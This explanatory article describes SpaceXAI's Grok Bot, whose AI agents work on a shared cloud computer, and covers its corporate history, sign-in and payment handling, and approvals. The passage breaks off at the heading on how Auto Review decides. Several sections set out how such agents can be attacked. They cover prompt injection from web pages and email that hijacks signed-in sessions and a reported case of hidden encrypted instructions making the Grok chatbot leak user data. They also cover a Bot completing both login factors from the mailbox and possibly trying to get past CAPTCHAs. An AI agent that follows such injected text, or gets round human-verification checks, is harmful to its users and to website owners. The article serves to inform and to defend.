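# Grok Bot: SpaceXAI's always-on AI agents and the cloud computer they work on

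## What Grok Bot is and how it came about

Grok Bot is a product for handing computer work to AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It picks an action, carries it out with software, looks at the result and picks the next action. Each agent in Grok Bot is called a "Bot" and has its own name and job. A user creates a Bot and writes to it in a chat window. The Bot works on a computer in a data centre, so the user can then close their laptop. The Bot later posts either the finished work or a question in the chat. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released the product on 11 August 2026 together with Cursor, a maker of AI tools for programmers. SpaceXAI has since changed its name to SpaceXSI.

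SpaceXAI's launch documentation, *Grok Bot*, gives a sample first job for someone in sales. The user asks the Bot for the week's list of prospective customers from Salesforce, a customer database, leaving out anyone a sales campaign is already contacting. The Bot must then research the top five companies on the web, in the office chat program Slack and in two data services, find whom to write to, and draft emails and LinkedIn messages in the user's style, ready for approval the next morning. An ordinary chatbot could write those drafts if somebody pasted in the right material, but a Bot has to fetch it from five places, four of which require a login.

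### How a Bot reaches other software

The computer is a virtual machine, a complete computer with its own disk and operating system that runs as software on a larger server. It has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), and files and logins stay on it from one job to the next. All of a user's Bots share one machine. It runs in Cursor's cloud, according to *Grok Bot*, the documentation on Cursor's site in early September.

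Many online services publish an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that other programs can use to fetch or change data without going through the screens people see. A connected app is a ready-made link to such a service, for instance Gmail or Slack, which the user switches on by authorising an account. The link gives the Bot only that account's rights. According to SpaceXAI's *Use Grok Bot*, a Google spreadsheet that its owner shared as view-only stays view-only for the Bot. A link can also use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard by which AI agents call outside tools, so a company can offer a Bot its own in-house tool without waiting for SpaceXAI to build the connection.

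When no connected app is available, the Bot falls back on computer use, reading the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. SpaceXAI emphasized this feature at launch because it lets the Bot use websites that have no clean API. Computer use is less dependable, though, and SpaceXAI recommends a connected app wherever one is available in the 12 November version of its *Frequently asked questions*. Some sites block automation or refuse traffic from cloud computers, and others show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. The Bot should then hand the step to the user.

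This range of software sets Grok Bot apart from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which InfoQ (2026) described as terminal-based tools mainly for software development. Grok Bot is also a separate app from SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok. Its users sign in with a Cursor account because of how two companies became one during 2026.

### From xAI to SpaceXSI

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026, by the date in the list of announcements that SpaceXSI (2026) keeps on its website. The merger reportedly valued the combined company at around $1.25 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*.

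Despite all that money, xAI was behind in agents. Musk had admitted that it trailed its competitors in coding and spoke of rebuilding it "from the foundations up" after several co-founders left, according to Tech Edition's *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent amid growing competition*. More than 50 researchers and engineers then reportedly left after the merger, including, according to Dataconomy (2026), key people in coding. The company's first coding agent, Grok Build, came out in May. Dataconomy covered the launch on 15 May, but SpaceXAI's list gives 25 May. The later entry is for an early beta open to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers, so the earlier launch may have been narrower.

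Cursor's coding assistant, which the San Francisco startup Anysphere launched in 2023, had spread quickly among professional programmers, while Musk's AI venture, xAI, had won little business adoption, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor wanted computing power, and in April the two sides agreed to build tools together. Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*. Cursor also gained access to xAI's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. SpaceX put their combined power at the equivalent of a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Cursor dropped a funding round that was already under way.

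SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and announced the decision in a regulatory filing in June, a week after its own stock-market debut (WTOP, 2026). The all-share deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX issued about 389.29 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*, which works out at roughly $154 each. Cursor told its customers to expect more capable models at lower cost. TNW's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* notes that Cursor's announcement included nothing about leadership changes and no product commitment beyond one new model.

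By then the partnership had produced a model, Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July and SpaceXAI's list dates to 16 July. Musk's company had changed its name from xAI to SpaceXAI on 6 July, as Gizmodo noted.

That name lasted about three months. On 4 October, after President Trump had called for the term "super intelligence", Musk wrote that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). He gave no date for the change, Reuters reported in *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). The new name was in use by 28 October, when Kovar's *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (2026) described a SpaceXSI network of more than 130 consultancies and software firms. The company's website can't be used to date the change, because even its announcements from May now use "SpaceXSI".

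### The launch of 11 August

Grok Bot came out three days before the Cursor deal closed. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), described it as an internal prototype that "took off across the company". Reporters placed the prototype at Cursor. TNW wrote in July that Cursor was building a general office agent, codenamed Sand, to compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, and repeated this in its launch coverage, *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. According to 龙's *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, The Information reported that internal testing at Cursor began in late June. The product also runs on Cursor's accounts and cloud, so the likeliest explanation is that Cursor built most of it and the Grok name came with the merger.

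Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* calls the release an "early beta". Only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use Grok Bot, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* puts the price at $120 a month and up. Large companies could join a waiting list. Grok Bot had iOS and desktop apps, though press accounts differed on which desktop systems it supported. TNW included Linux, but Cursor's documentation from early September still ruled out a Linux app. Musk wrote on X that he would widen the test once his staff had fixed the early version's basic problems and released the next model, Grok 4.6, later that week. Grok 4.6 came out the following day.

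SpaceXAI explained whom the product was for mostly by describing how its own offices used it. According to the launch post, teams there had set up Bots for outbound sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes. One Bot updated customer records from call transcripts and drafted follow-ups. Another found desks for new hires and processed invoices that arrived by email. An engineering Bot reproduced a fault in the product, filed a ticket and passed the repair to a debugging Bot. The post's list of uses doesn't include finance, but invoices and expenses appear throughout the examples; 龙 recounts one in which a Bot pulls receipts out of Gmail and files the expense reports. These examples and the sales jobs suggest a product for people who spend their day moving information between a mailbox and a database.

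The praise in the launch post came from employees too. Bennett, in sales, felt "2-3x more efficient" because the Bot did the work "without me verifying and reviewing". Some of that saving is time he no longer spends checking, and his estimate leaves out the harm from any mistakes that checking would have caught.

Outside reactions were mixed, and much of the doubt concerned the maker. Constellation Research compared Grok Bot to a "user friendly OpenClaw", referring to the open-source personal agent, and noted that SpaceXAI had given out early access and "not surprisingly landed glowing reviews". The announcement drew more than nine million views on X, according to 龙. In the replies, a SuperGrok Heavy subscriber said the sign-in system had failed to recognise their plan, and someone else asked whether Grok Bot was the same thing as ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork. Readers commenting on MacRumors'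 *Grok Bot Brings Always-On AI Agents to macOS and iOS* (2026) were harsher. In one of the two most popular comments, a reader called it "straight-up malware", and another reader was less uneasy about the product ("the what") than about its maker ("the who").

People had a concrete reason to be uneasy. A researcher had found that Grok Build, the coding agent from May, was uploading programmers' entire code repositories to cloud storage, including, according to TNW, any passwords and keys saved in them. SpaceXAI then changed the behaviour, and a few weeks later it was asking people to let its agents sign in to their email. MacRumors remarked that SpaceXAI had given no details of how the sign-in worked, and eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) complained that the company had published nothing specific to Bots on credentials, approval rules, action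 logs or how to undo mistakes.

eWeek overstated this somewhat. Cursor's launch post already pointed to a page on approvals, security and privacy, and Constellation Research could report that the cloud computer encrypts its data and that users can opt out of having their data train models. But encryption is no use to a company whose Bot has just sent the wrong invoice, and eWeek was right to ask what happens then.

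### From August to November

The wider access Musk had promised took ten days to begin. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that logs changes to xAI's documentation, recorded the first additional plans on 21 August, and cheaper ones followed within the week. *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans* (Hall) reported that apps for Android and the iPad arrived in early September. In October Musk announced that Grok Bot could also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026). Grok Bot also lost its beta label at some point. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes) treats the product as out of beta, but SpaceXSI's list of announcements, which runs to mid-October, doesn't mention the change. The expansion made Grok Bot easier to get, but it also made it harder to work out how to buy it. By 8 November, *SpaceXAI Grok Bot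 availability just keeps growing* (Parvez, 2026) was warning readers of a "jumble of subscription plans".

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | SpaceX acquires xAI | SpaceXSI |
| April | SpaceX and Cursor become partners; SpaceX gains the option to buy | Crowdfund Insider |
| May | xAI releases Grok Build, its first coding agent | Dataconomy |
| 6 July | xAI takes the name SpaceXAI | Gizmodo |
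| 11 August | Grok Bot opens in early beta | SpaceXAI |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 | SpaceXSI |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes the purchase of Cursor | Crowdfund Insider |
| 21 August | First extension to more plans | Tech Dev Notes |
| 26 August | SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and all Cursor Teams plans gain access | SpaceXSI |
| 29 August | Closer integration with the social network X | SpaceXSI |
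| 3 September | Enterprise release | SpaceXSI |
| 28 September | Team Bots, which a whole team can share | SpaceXSI |
| 4 October | Musk announces the name SpaceXSI | Chu |
| 12 October | The X Subscription puts Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium on one plan | SpaceXSI |
| 12 November | Documentation covers macOS, Windows, Linux, iOS and Android | SpaceXSI |

By November the company was also pitching Grok Bot to a wider public. The 7 November version of its documentation, *Grok Bot*, opens with building a slide deck, running a marketing campaign, booking a table for dinner and keeping a calendar up to date. Its examples are more cautious than the August slogan about finishing jobs "end to end". Of the six that use a particular connected app, five stop at a draft for the user to edit, approve or send, and the sixth produces a plan for the week for the user to read on Sunday evening.

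## The cloud computer the Bots share, and the models that run them

SpaceXAI hasn't always been clear that a user's Bots share one cloud computer. *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), its 3 September announcement, says, "Each Bot runs on its own computer in the cloud." *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), an essay SpaceXAI published the same day, similarly says, "Each Bot has its own computer." But *Use the computer and apps*, a SpaceXAI documentation page dated 12 November, says, "Every Bot on your account uses the same computer."

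The product didn't change between the two descriptions. Cursor's launch post of 11 August already included both, with a paragraph headed "A computer of its own" directly above one explaining that a user's Bots share a computer. The documentation correctly describes the computer as shared and lists what the Bots share, including the browser's cookies. Grok Bot also fails in the way a shared machine would. In *Grokbot*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user whose Bot had stopped answering found that a new one failed too. Cursor's staff replied that the user's computer was stuck and that a new Bot couldn't help because all the user's Bots ran on it.

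The September wording probably meant only that the computer isn't the user's laptop. The passage's heading in the design essay is "Their computer, not yours", and by 7 November the documentation's overview page described Bots that "share a persistent cloud computer". Still, a company that took the September sentence literally would wrongly think its finance Bot and its marketing Bot were isolated from each other.

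Each Bot has its own screen, so several Bots can click around in different windows at the same time, though any one Bot can do only one such task at a time. The setup is roughly like several people using one PC under the same login, each with their own monitor and keyboard. The exception is the Team Bot, which several colleagues can talk to. In a private chat, it usually works on the computer of the person it is chatting with, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, but in a Slack channel or group chat it uses one computer of its own.

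### What the machine consists of

The computer runs a Debian-family version of Linux on a Firecracker microVM. Firecracker is an open-source program that divides a large server into many small virtual machines. Each Grok Bot user gets one of these machines, with its own kernel, memory and virtual devices, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*.

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program has to go through it to reach the disk, the network or more memory. Lighter ways of dividing up a server, such as containers, run many customers' programs on one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose one customer's data to another. Each microVM has its own kernel, so a malicious program that takes over the kernel controls only its own user's machine. To get any further, it would have to break through Firecracker itself or the processor features that keep the machines'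 memory apart, both of which are strong barriers. The FAQ states flatly that one user cannot reach another's computer, but in *Approvals, security, and privacy* SpaceXAI asks users not to assume any protection beyond what Cursor commits to in its published security documents.

No such barrier separates the Bots inside the machine. They share browser sessions, saved credentials for command-line tools and a project folder, `/workspace`. By default they can also run commands as root, the Linux account that can read and change everything, so ordinary file permissions couldn't keep one Bot out of another's folder.

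"Always-on" refers to the Bots' availability. The computer they share hibernates when idle and wakes when there is work, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* (23 November). Files and browser sessions are stored on a durable disk, so they persist from one run of the machine to the next.

A software update changes only Grok Bot's own programs, while a computer update replaces the whole machine with a newer one. A computer update keeps the user's files and logins but deletes any applications or software packages a Bot has installed, along with some project folders that a programmer can regenerate. If the computer stops responding, the user can also force a rebuild with "Recover" or "Reset". Both restore the last saved data, so very recent work can be lost if the service couldn't reach the machine to save it first.

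*Use the computer and apps* says logins survive a rebuild, but the security FAQ says sign-in sessions can drop when Cursor recreates a computer. Both can be true, since a website may refuse an old session even if the browser has kept it. A user who relies on an overnight job should expect to sign in again now and then.

Conversations are safer because Cursor keeps them outside the computer, so even a command that wiped the whole disk would leave them intact. Copes recommends treating the machine as a managed workstation and copying finished work to where it belongs, such as a document store or a customer database. That seems right, especially as customers can't restore an individual computer to an earlier point in time.

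Because the Bots share one computer, none of them can finish a reply while it is unreachable. In the *Grokbot* thread, a user reported that after an update of the computer, even a plain text question failed on every Bot, old or new. In another thread on Cursor's forum, a user had been cut off for more than 48 hours. Resetting the computer and reinstalling the app hadn't helped because, Cursor's staff explained, the fault was on their side. Creating more Bots gives no protection against such failures, though two threads are too few to tell how often they happen.

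### One job, from the phone to the spreadsheet

Suppose someone uses a phone to ask a Bot to copy this month's charges from a supplier's website into a Google spreadsheet. The phone app only sends the message to Cursor's servers, which apply any rules the user's company has set, choose a language model and send it the request. The model may run in another company's data centre.

The model replies with an action, such as opening the supplier's website, and the cloud computer carries it out. The result, in this case the loaded page, goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Grok Bot labels anything from outside as untrusted data before the model reads it. The loop continues until the Bot has found the charges, pausing if a step needs the user's approval.

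The spreadsheet part takes a different route. If the user has connected Google Sheets, Cursor's servers send the command straight to Google, and the cloud computer plays no part. The servers attach an OAuth token, a digital key that Google issued when the user authorised the connection. Only the result comes back to the model. Neither the model nor the cloud computer ever receives the token, so a Bot can edit the spreadsheet but can't copy the key and take it elsewhere. (Some custom tools work differently: an MCP server that starts from a typed command runs on the cloud computer itself, and every other Bot of that user can use it too.)

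When the Bot finishes, it posts the outcome in the chat. By then, data about the supplier's charges has passed through Cursor's cloud, a model provider and Google, though the user has seen only a phone and a spreadsheet.

### Connected apps, websites and blocked addresses

A Bot uses the browser only when no connected app can do the job. If it lands on the sign-in page of a site that has an app, it switches to the app or offers the user a button to connect it. If a user asks it to edit a Google Doc when only Google Drive is connected, it adds the Google Docs app before resorting to the browser.

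Copes explains why this order makes sense. Through an app, the Bot calls a named operation and gets structured data back. In a browser, it has to find the right button on a page whose layout may have changed. One app call can replace a series of screenshots, clicks and retries, and use less of the user's allowance. A click can also look successful on the screen when the website's server has rejected it, so for important work Copes has the Bot save evidence as it goes, such as confirmation numbers and the address of the final page. For repeated jobs, Copes would also try a service's official API or command-line tool before the browser.

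Even someone who has connected every available app still needs the browser, because the apps have gaps too. In mid-November, the Google Calendar app could create an event but couldn't add a Zoom link through Google's Zoom add-on or change the settings of a Google Meet call. The app for Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, could only read. Gmail allowed only one mailbox at a time, although Notion allowed several accounts. A known error with no workaround prevented users from authorising Zoom's own app from the desktop.

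The browser's biggest handicap is that it runs in a data centre. A website can usually tell from a visitor's IP address whether the connection comes from a home, an office or a data centre. Human visitors rarely come from data centres, so some sites treat a data-centre address as a sign of automation and block it. All customers' Grok Bot computers also share a fixed set of addresses, and Cursor doesn't sell private ones. A site that blocked those addresses because of one customer's Bots would block everyone else's too. A company that opens its own systems to these addresses also admits traffic from every Grok Bot customer.

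The symptoms can look like a broken computer. According to SpaceXAI's *Troubleshooting* (19 November), the Bot may report a timeout, a security error or a page that never loads, even though the same site opens normally on the user's laptop. Resetting the cloud computer won't help, but the user can turn on a setting called "Route traffic through this computer", which Copes dates to 22 September. The Bot still works in the cloud, but its web traffic passes through the user's desktop and reaches the website from a home or office address. This works only while the desktop app is open, so the user loses one benefit of a cloud computer, being able to close the laptop and leave.

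Sources disagree about what a Bot can reach by this route. Copes writes that it can reach anything on the user's local network, such as a test server in the office. According to SpaceXAI's *Connect to private networks*, dated 11 November, Grok Bot blocks private addresses on this route unless someone has allowed them for the organisation. The official page is the better guide because it describes the block in detail, including a counter of the sites refused during the session. But the product changes quickly, and Copes may have correctly described an earlier version. Copes also reports that, since 10 November, a Bot's computer has been able to join a user's network on Tailscale, a service that links chosen devices privately, and reach whatever private systems that network's access rules permit.

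### Commands on the user's own computer

Routing traffic gives the Bots an internet connection. A separate setting lets them act on the user's computer, where they can run commands, read files and move files to and from the cloud. This is useful when a document or program exists only on that computer, or when a script has to contact a service that blocks cloud traffic. It is also far riskier, because a personal computer tends to hold years of files that the user never chose to give an AI agent.

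The default is "Ask every time", and the request shows the exact command. The alternatives are "Always allow" and "Never allow". Each desktop has its own setting, according to Cursor's *Settings and notifications*, but individual Bots don't, so a user who picks "Always allow" to stop one Bot from asking allows all of them. *Grok Bot security* distinguishes this permission from Auto Review, the model that checks Bots' actions on the cloud computer, so users can't rely on Auto Review to catch a bad command on a laptop. SpaceXAI recommends "Never allow" unless a Bot has a specific reason to work on local files.

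In November, a fault in the setting made some Bots report that users had forbidden local access when they had allowed it, and users could not clear the error. This was annoying, but much less harmful than it would have been to give Bots access that users had forbidden.

### What happens after a Bot signs in to a bank

A user might have a finance Bot and a marketing Bot. To download bank statements, the finance Bot needs to be signed in to the bank's website on the cloud computer. Grok Bot can fill in the password without showing it to the model. The site then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that the user needn't enter the password again.

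An hour later, the marketing Bot opens the bank's address on its own screen. The browser sends the cookie and the account appears. The marketing Bot didn't need the password, so hiding it made no difference.

The marketing Bot can already reach the bank account, but several things might still prevent harm. The bank may end the session after ten minutes or require a code before it transfers money. The Bot's instructions give it no reason to visit a bank, and an approval request might stop it if it tried to make a payment.

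A marketing Bot could open the bank's site by mistake, but prompt injection is more worrying. In prompt injection, text on a web page or in an email tries to make an agent follow someone else's instructions, and a marketing Bot may spend all day reading pages written by strangers. The bank session is therefore only as safe as the most exposed Bot on the machine. Keeping the finance Bot off the open web adds little protection while another Bot browses with the same cookies.

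SpaceXAI's security pages warn users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary, and *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says that Bots isolate "personalities and workspaces, not compute". Deleting the finance Bot wouldn't stop other Bots from reaching the bank account, because the files and browser sessions stay on the computer, so the user has to sign out of the bank.

It is safer to avoid the bank's website altogether. Copes describes a Finance app, available since 26 September, that connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a service behind many budgeting programs. The connection is read-only, so the marketing Bot couldn't use it to move money, but it could still see the balances because every Bot can use every connected app. For complete separation, SpaceXAI advises giving the sensitive work its own Cursor user, which has a separate computer with its own logins. This means managing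 a second account, and the two sets of Bots can no longer pass files through a shared disk.

Cursor already knew how to give each agent its own computer. Anthropic's event page, *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), lists a talk scheduled for May by two Cursor engineering heads on how each of the company's coding agents got an isolated virtual machine. Grok Bot can hand programming tasks to such agents, which run on separate computers. The designers probably chose a shared computer for the Bots because of the needs of office work. A coding agent can do a lot with a copy of the code, whereas an office Bot may need a dozen logins, and few people would want to repeat those for every Bot they create. Sharing also lets one Bot pick up a file where another left it. This arrangement is reasonable for Bots that do similar work with similar accounts, but it is a poor choice for anybody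 who wants to keep a bank account on the same machine as a Bot that reads the open web.

### Who chooses the model

Grok Bot picks a model for each task, either one of SpaceXAI's own or one from an outside supplier, and the choice can change from one request to the next, according to SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* of 12 November. Users can't choose a model or rule one out. They also can't find out afterwards which one was used, because the usage records show only "Grok Bot usage". If a company has restricted which models its programmers may use in Cursor, those restrictions don't apply to Grok Bot.

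SpaceXAI says its rule is to use whichever model is most likely to produce the best outcome. Its own models were built for this sort of work. Axios reported in July that the company was pitching Grok 4.5 more for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot, and Musk described it as an "Opus-class model", after Anthropic's Opus line, but faster and cheaper. Yet Grok Bot also sends some tasks to Claude Opus 5.5. If SpaceXAI follows its rule, it expects a competitor's model to do those tasks better.

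There is a good case for letting the service choose the model. Someone who wants invoices filed has no reason to keep track of which AI model is best each month, and the company can switch to a better one without asking millions of people to change a setting. But nobody outside the company can check how well it chooses. Users pay the same price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies meter their models) even when a task goes to Opus 5.5, while SpaceXAI's own costs presumably differ from model to model. That gives the company a reason to favour the cheaper model in close cases. There is no evidence that it does, but users would have no way of noticing.

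The secrecy also makes faults harder to trace. If a weekly report comes out well for a month and then goes wrong, the cause might be a redesigned website, an expired login or a different model, and the user can investigate only the first two. Similarly, two reviewers who give Grok Bot the same task may be testing different models without knowing it, and a buyer can't judge from a Grok 4.6 benchmark score how well a Bot will perform, because a different model may be running it.

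## How Bots sign in and pay without being told the password

A password typed into a Bot's chat would go to the language model with the rest of the message. Grok Bot can switch models between requests, and some of those models belong to outside companies, so several companies might soon have the password. SpaceXAI therefore tells users never to put passwords or one-time codes in ordinary chat, and Grok Bot has other ways to enter them on a website.

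At first, users mostly had to type in passwords themselves. In an earlier, undated version of its guide to approvals, SpaceXAI had the Bot hand control of its computer to the user for passwords, two-factor codes, CAPTCHAs and payment confirmations. This kept the secrets away from the model, but a Bot that reached a login page at night had to wait until the user woke up. By mid-November, a Bot could get through many password pages by itself.

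### Where a Bot looks for a password

According to SpaceXAI's documentation of 12 November, the Bot looks for a login when no connected app can do the job. It tries Vault first, then a password manager such as 1Password, and asks the user only if both fail.

Vault is Grok Bot's own store of logins, payment cards and contact details. Users add items in the settings or import logins from another password manager, as Cursor explains. If a user has saved the login for a supplier's website, for example, the Bot can see that the login exists but can't see the password. The Bot selects the login, and software outside the model enters the password. SpaceXAI calls this filling "by reference", because the model handles only a pointer to the password. A Bot can normally sign in this way without waiting for its user, so Vault suits work that runs overnight.

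If the login isn't in Vault but the user has connected 1Password, the Bot posts a chat card that names the website. The user opens the request in 1Password, chooses which logins to share and approves it. 1Password then fills the login into the Bot's browser. On 22 October, 1Password announced this service for agents from several makers. According to 1Password (2026), an agent has to prove its identity with a unique digital key, and the user approves the request on their own device, which confirms that the approval came from them.

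Once a user shares a login, the Bot can use it in later chats and asks for approval again only if 1Password stops allowing it. This comes fairly close to permanent access, although 1Password's product chief, Aashish Tripathi, said at the launch that an agent should do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account".

In mid-November, the link to 1Password was still rolling out. It worked with personal and family accounts but drew only on the user's own vault, so a family that keeps its streaming or electricity login in a shared vault would have to move or copy it first. McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that the service can also fill one-time codes, but SpaceXAI's instructions for Grok Bot describe only logins.

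If neither store has the password, the Bot shows a Secure Form in the chat. The user types the password there, and Grok Bot fills it into the web page by reference, as it does with a Vault login. A similar masked card collects API keys, the passwords that programs use to access one another.

Unlike passwords saved in Vault, one-time codes sent by email are visible to the Bot, which can read them from a connected Gmail or Outlook account or from its own inbox. A code usually expires within minutes, so a leaked one does less harm than a leaked password. The bigger problem is that a Bot with both a Vault login and access to the mailbox can supply both factors, even though the second is meant to stop someone who has only the password. Many websites also send password-reset links by email, so a Bot with mailbox access can get into accounts whose passwords were never saved in Vault. Where a website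 offers a phone prompt as the second factor, choosing it keeps a person involved, because the Bot can't answer the prompt.

### When the user takes over

A takeover begins when filling in a form isn't enough. The cases SpaceXAI lists include single sign-on (one company login that opens many work apps), passkeys, approvals on another device, QR codes, bank verification of card payments, and sites that explicitly require a human.

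The Bot also hands CAPTCHAs to the user, but SpaceXAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether it tries to solve them first. According to the page on using the computer, the Bot hands over a CAPTCHA "it couldn't get past", which suggests that it tries. SpaceXAI writes in its FAQ, dated the same day, that the Bot should give such steps to the user "rather than bypassing them". The difference matters to website owners who use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out.

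Bots can't sign in with passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that replace passwords. A passkey is often stored on the user's laptop or phone and unlocked there with a fingerprint or face scan, but the Bot's browser runs on another machine. Taking control of that machine's screen doesn't help, because it has no fingerprint reader. The Bot's browser can use a YubiKey, a hardware security key, plugged into the user's Mac or Windows desktop, but SpaceXAI requires the user to approve every use.

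Suppose a Bot needs a report from a work app that uses Okta, a single sign-on service. The takeover would go like this:

1. The Bot reaches Okta's login page, stops and posts a card marked "Action needed". If notifications are on and the user is at their desktop, the alert appears there first, and their phone gets one about three minutes later if they haven't opened the chat.
2. The user chooses "Take over" and controls the Bot's screen from their own.
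3. They sign in with a method their company allows on that machine, such as a password followed by a prompt on their phone. Face ID won't work.
4. They check that the signed-in page has loaded, choose "I'm done" and tell the Bot to continue from there.

The Bot then fetches the report in a browser that is already signed in, and the user's other Bots can use the same session. The next day's report may not need a takeover. However, some sites end sessions quickly or ask for verification before each sensitive action, so an overnight job on one of these sites still needs someone awake to sign in or verify the action. SpaceXAI concedes that users can't always avoid this.

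### Connected apps and the Bot's borrowed identity

A connected app uses an OAuth token, so the user doesn't give Grok Bot a password. The token stays on Cursor's servers, where the Bot can't reach it.

A token can also give much less access than a password. The Gmail app can search, read, draft, send and label mail, while someone signed in to Google's website could also open the account's other services and settings. The user can cancel the token at Google without changing their password. Where a service has an app that can do the job, using it is the safest way to give a Bot access.

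However it signs in, the Bot acts under its user's identity. According to SpaceXAI's security page, it has no credentials of its own and can't have more access than its user. In Slack, for example, it posts under the user's name and only in channels where that person can post. SpaceXAI presents this as an advantage for companies, which can trace every action to a named employee and have no separate machine accounts to manage. But a colleague who gets a Slack message can't tell from the sender's name whether that person or their Bot wrote it.

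SpaceXAI allows one exception to the limit on access, for connectors that a team manages. These may use the team's credentials or those of a service account, which belongs to a program or group instead of one person. A Bot using such a connector might therefore reach records that its user couldn't open alone.

Team Bots look like a second exception. The apps, files and secrets that an owner adds to a Team Bot work in every colleague's chat with it, so colleagues can use the owner's access. SpaceXAI therefore advises owners to add only keys and files they are happy for everyone on the Bot to use. But Vault isn't available on Team Bots, so the owner's saved passwords and cards stay out of them.

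Bots can also sign up for new services under an identity that is partly their own, using the inbox mentioned earlier. A user can claim one address at mail.grokbot.com, which all their Bots share. A Bot needs the user's permission to pick up the verification code or link when it signs up. The user can't rename or delete the address later.

### Payment cards are less well hidden

At checkout, a Bot can pay with a card saved in Vault, a card the user types into a Secure Form, or a connected wallet. 1Password doesn't fill in card details.

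In chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see a saved card's number and security code, unlike a password, so that it can type them at the checkout. SpaceXAI states this on its security page and in its guide to approvals, both dated 23 November. But in an undated copy of the security FAQ on Cursor's website, SpaceXAI claims that Grok Bot fills in saved cards, like logins, without the model seeing them. The November pages are more likely to be current, and they describe the exception for cards in detail.

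A card number is in one respect more dangerous than a password, because it works in almost any online shop rather than on a single website. Someone could build a malicious page to trick the Bot into typing the number into the wrong form. If an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the number. Cursor's agreements bar model providers from keeping prompts, though the providers may store data that their abuse filters flag.

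A saved card also fills at checkout without a separate approval each time. Users who want to approve every payment can leave "Securely save to Bot's vault" unticked when they enter a card in a Secure Form, and delete any card already in Vault. The Bot then has to ask for the card again at the next purchase, and the user can refuse by leaving the form empty.

A wallet makes this less tedious. The payments company Stripe lists Grok Bot among the agents that work with its wallet, Link. The agent sends a request for a specific purchase, the customer approves it, and Link returns a payment credential that works only once, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. The Link app creates a virtual card number for each purchase and keeps a record of it, and a number that leaked afterwards would be of little use to a thief. Customers can also approve a budget for the agent to spend, but then they no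 longer see each payment in advance.

Link with approval for each purchase seems clearly better than a card in Vault for anyone who shops through a Bot more than occasionally. The other wallets SpaceXAI names are X Money and Shop Pay, and a Bot can use Shop Pay only in Shopify shops.

### What a hidden password protects against

A Secure Form is much better than pasting a password into the conversation because the Bot's model never receives the password. A malicious web page can't trick the Bot into revealing it, so the attacker can't use it to sign in later from another computer or try it on the user's other accounts, which is a common danger because people reuse passwords. The chat history also contains no copy for someone to find.

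But an attacker who can steer a signed-in Bot may not need the password, since they could steal someone's mail by getting the Bot to forward it. Researchers at the security firm Adversa AI found a comparable weakness in the Grok chatbot, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026). They hid encrypted instructions in web content, and the chatbot decrypted and followed them, leaking users' names, locations and chat histories. The finding doesn't show that a Bot would fall for the same trick, but it does show how an agent can leak data it has permission to read. Hiding the password from a Bot doesn't remove this risk, because the Bot can still read the data in the account.

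Deleting a login from Vault or deleting a Bot can leave the browser signed in, so the user should also sign out of the website.

Filling by reference hides a password from the model but doesn't keep it off the machine. The password still has to pass through a browser on the cloud computer, where Bots can run commands as root by default. A program with root access could in principle read what is on a web page or copy the browser's cookies, which might let an attacker use the account from elsewhere until the session ended. A Bot would have to go well out of its way to do this, and other safeguards might stop it, but filling by reference wouldn't.

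Users also have to trust the company that runs the service. When Grok Build was found to be uploading whole code repositories, SpaceXAI promised to delete the data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out that developers whose code contained passwords or keys might still have to replace them, because somebody might already have seen them. Users who are wary of Vault can keep their logins in 1Password, so that Grok Bot's makers store fewer of them, but each password still passes through a browser in Cursor's cloud whenever a Bot signs in with it.

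## When a Bot must ask a person first

Once a Bot has signed in to a mailbox or an accounting system, it can do most of what its user can do there. How much it does without asking depends largely on Auto Review, a separate AI model that checks the Bot's proposed actions before they run. Auto Review is on by default and lets most actions run without a question.

### How Auto Review decides

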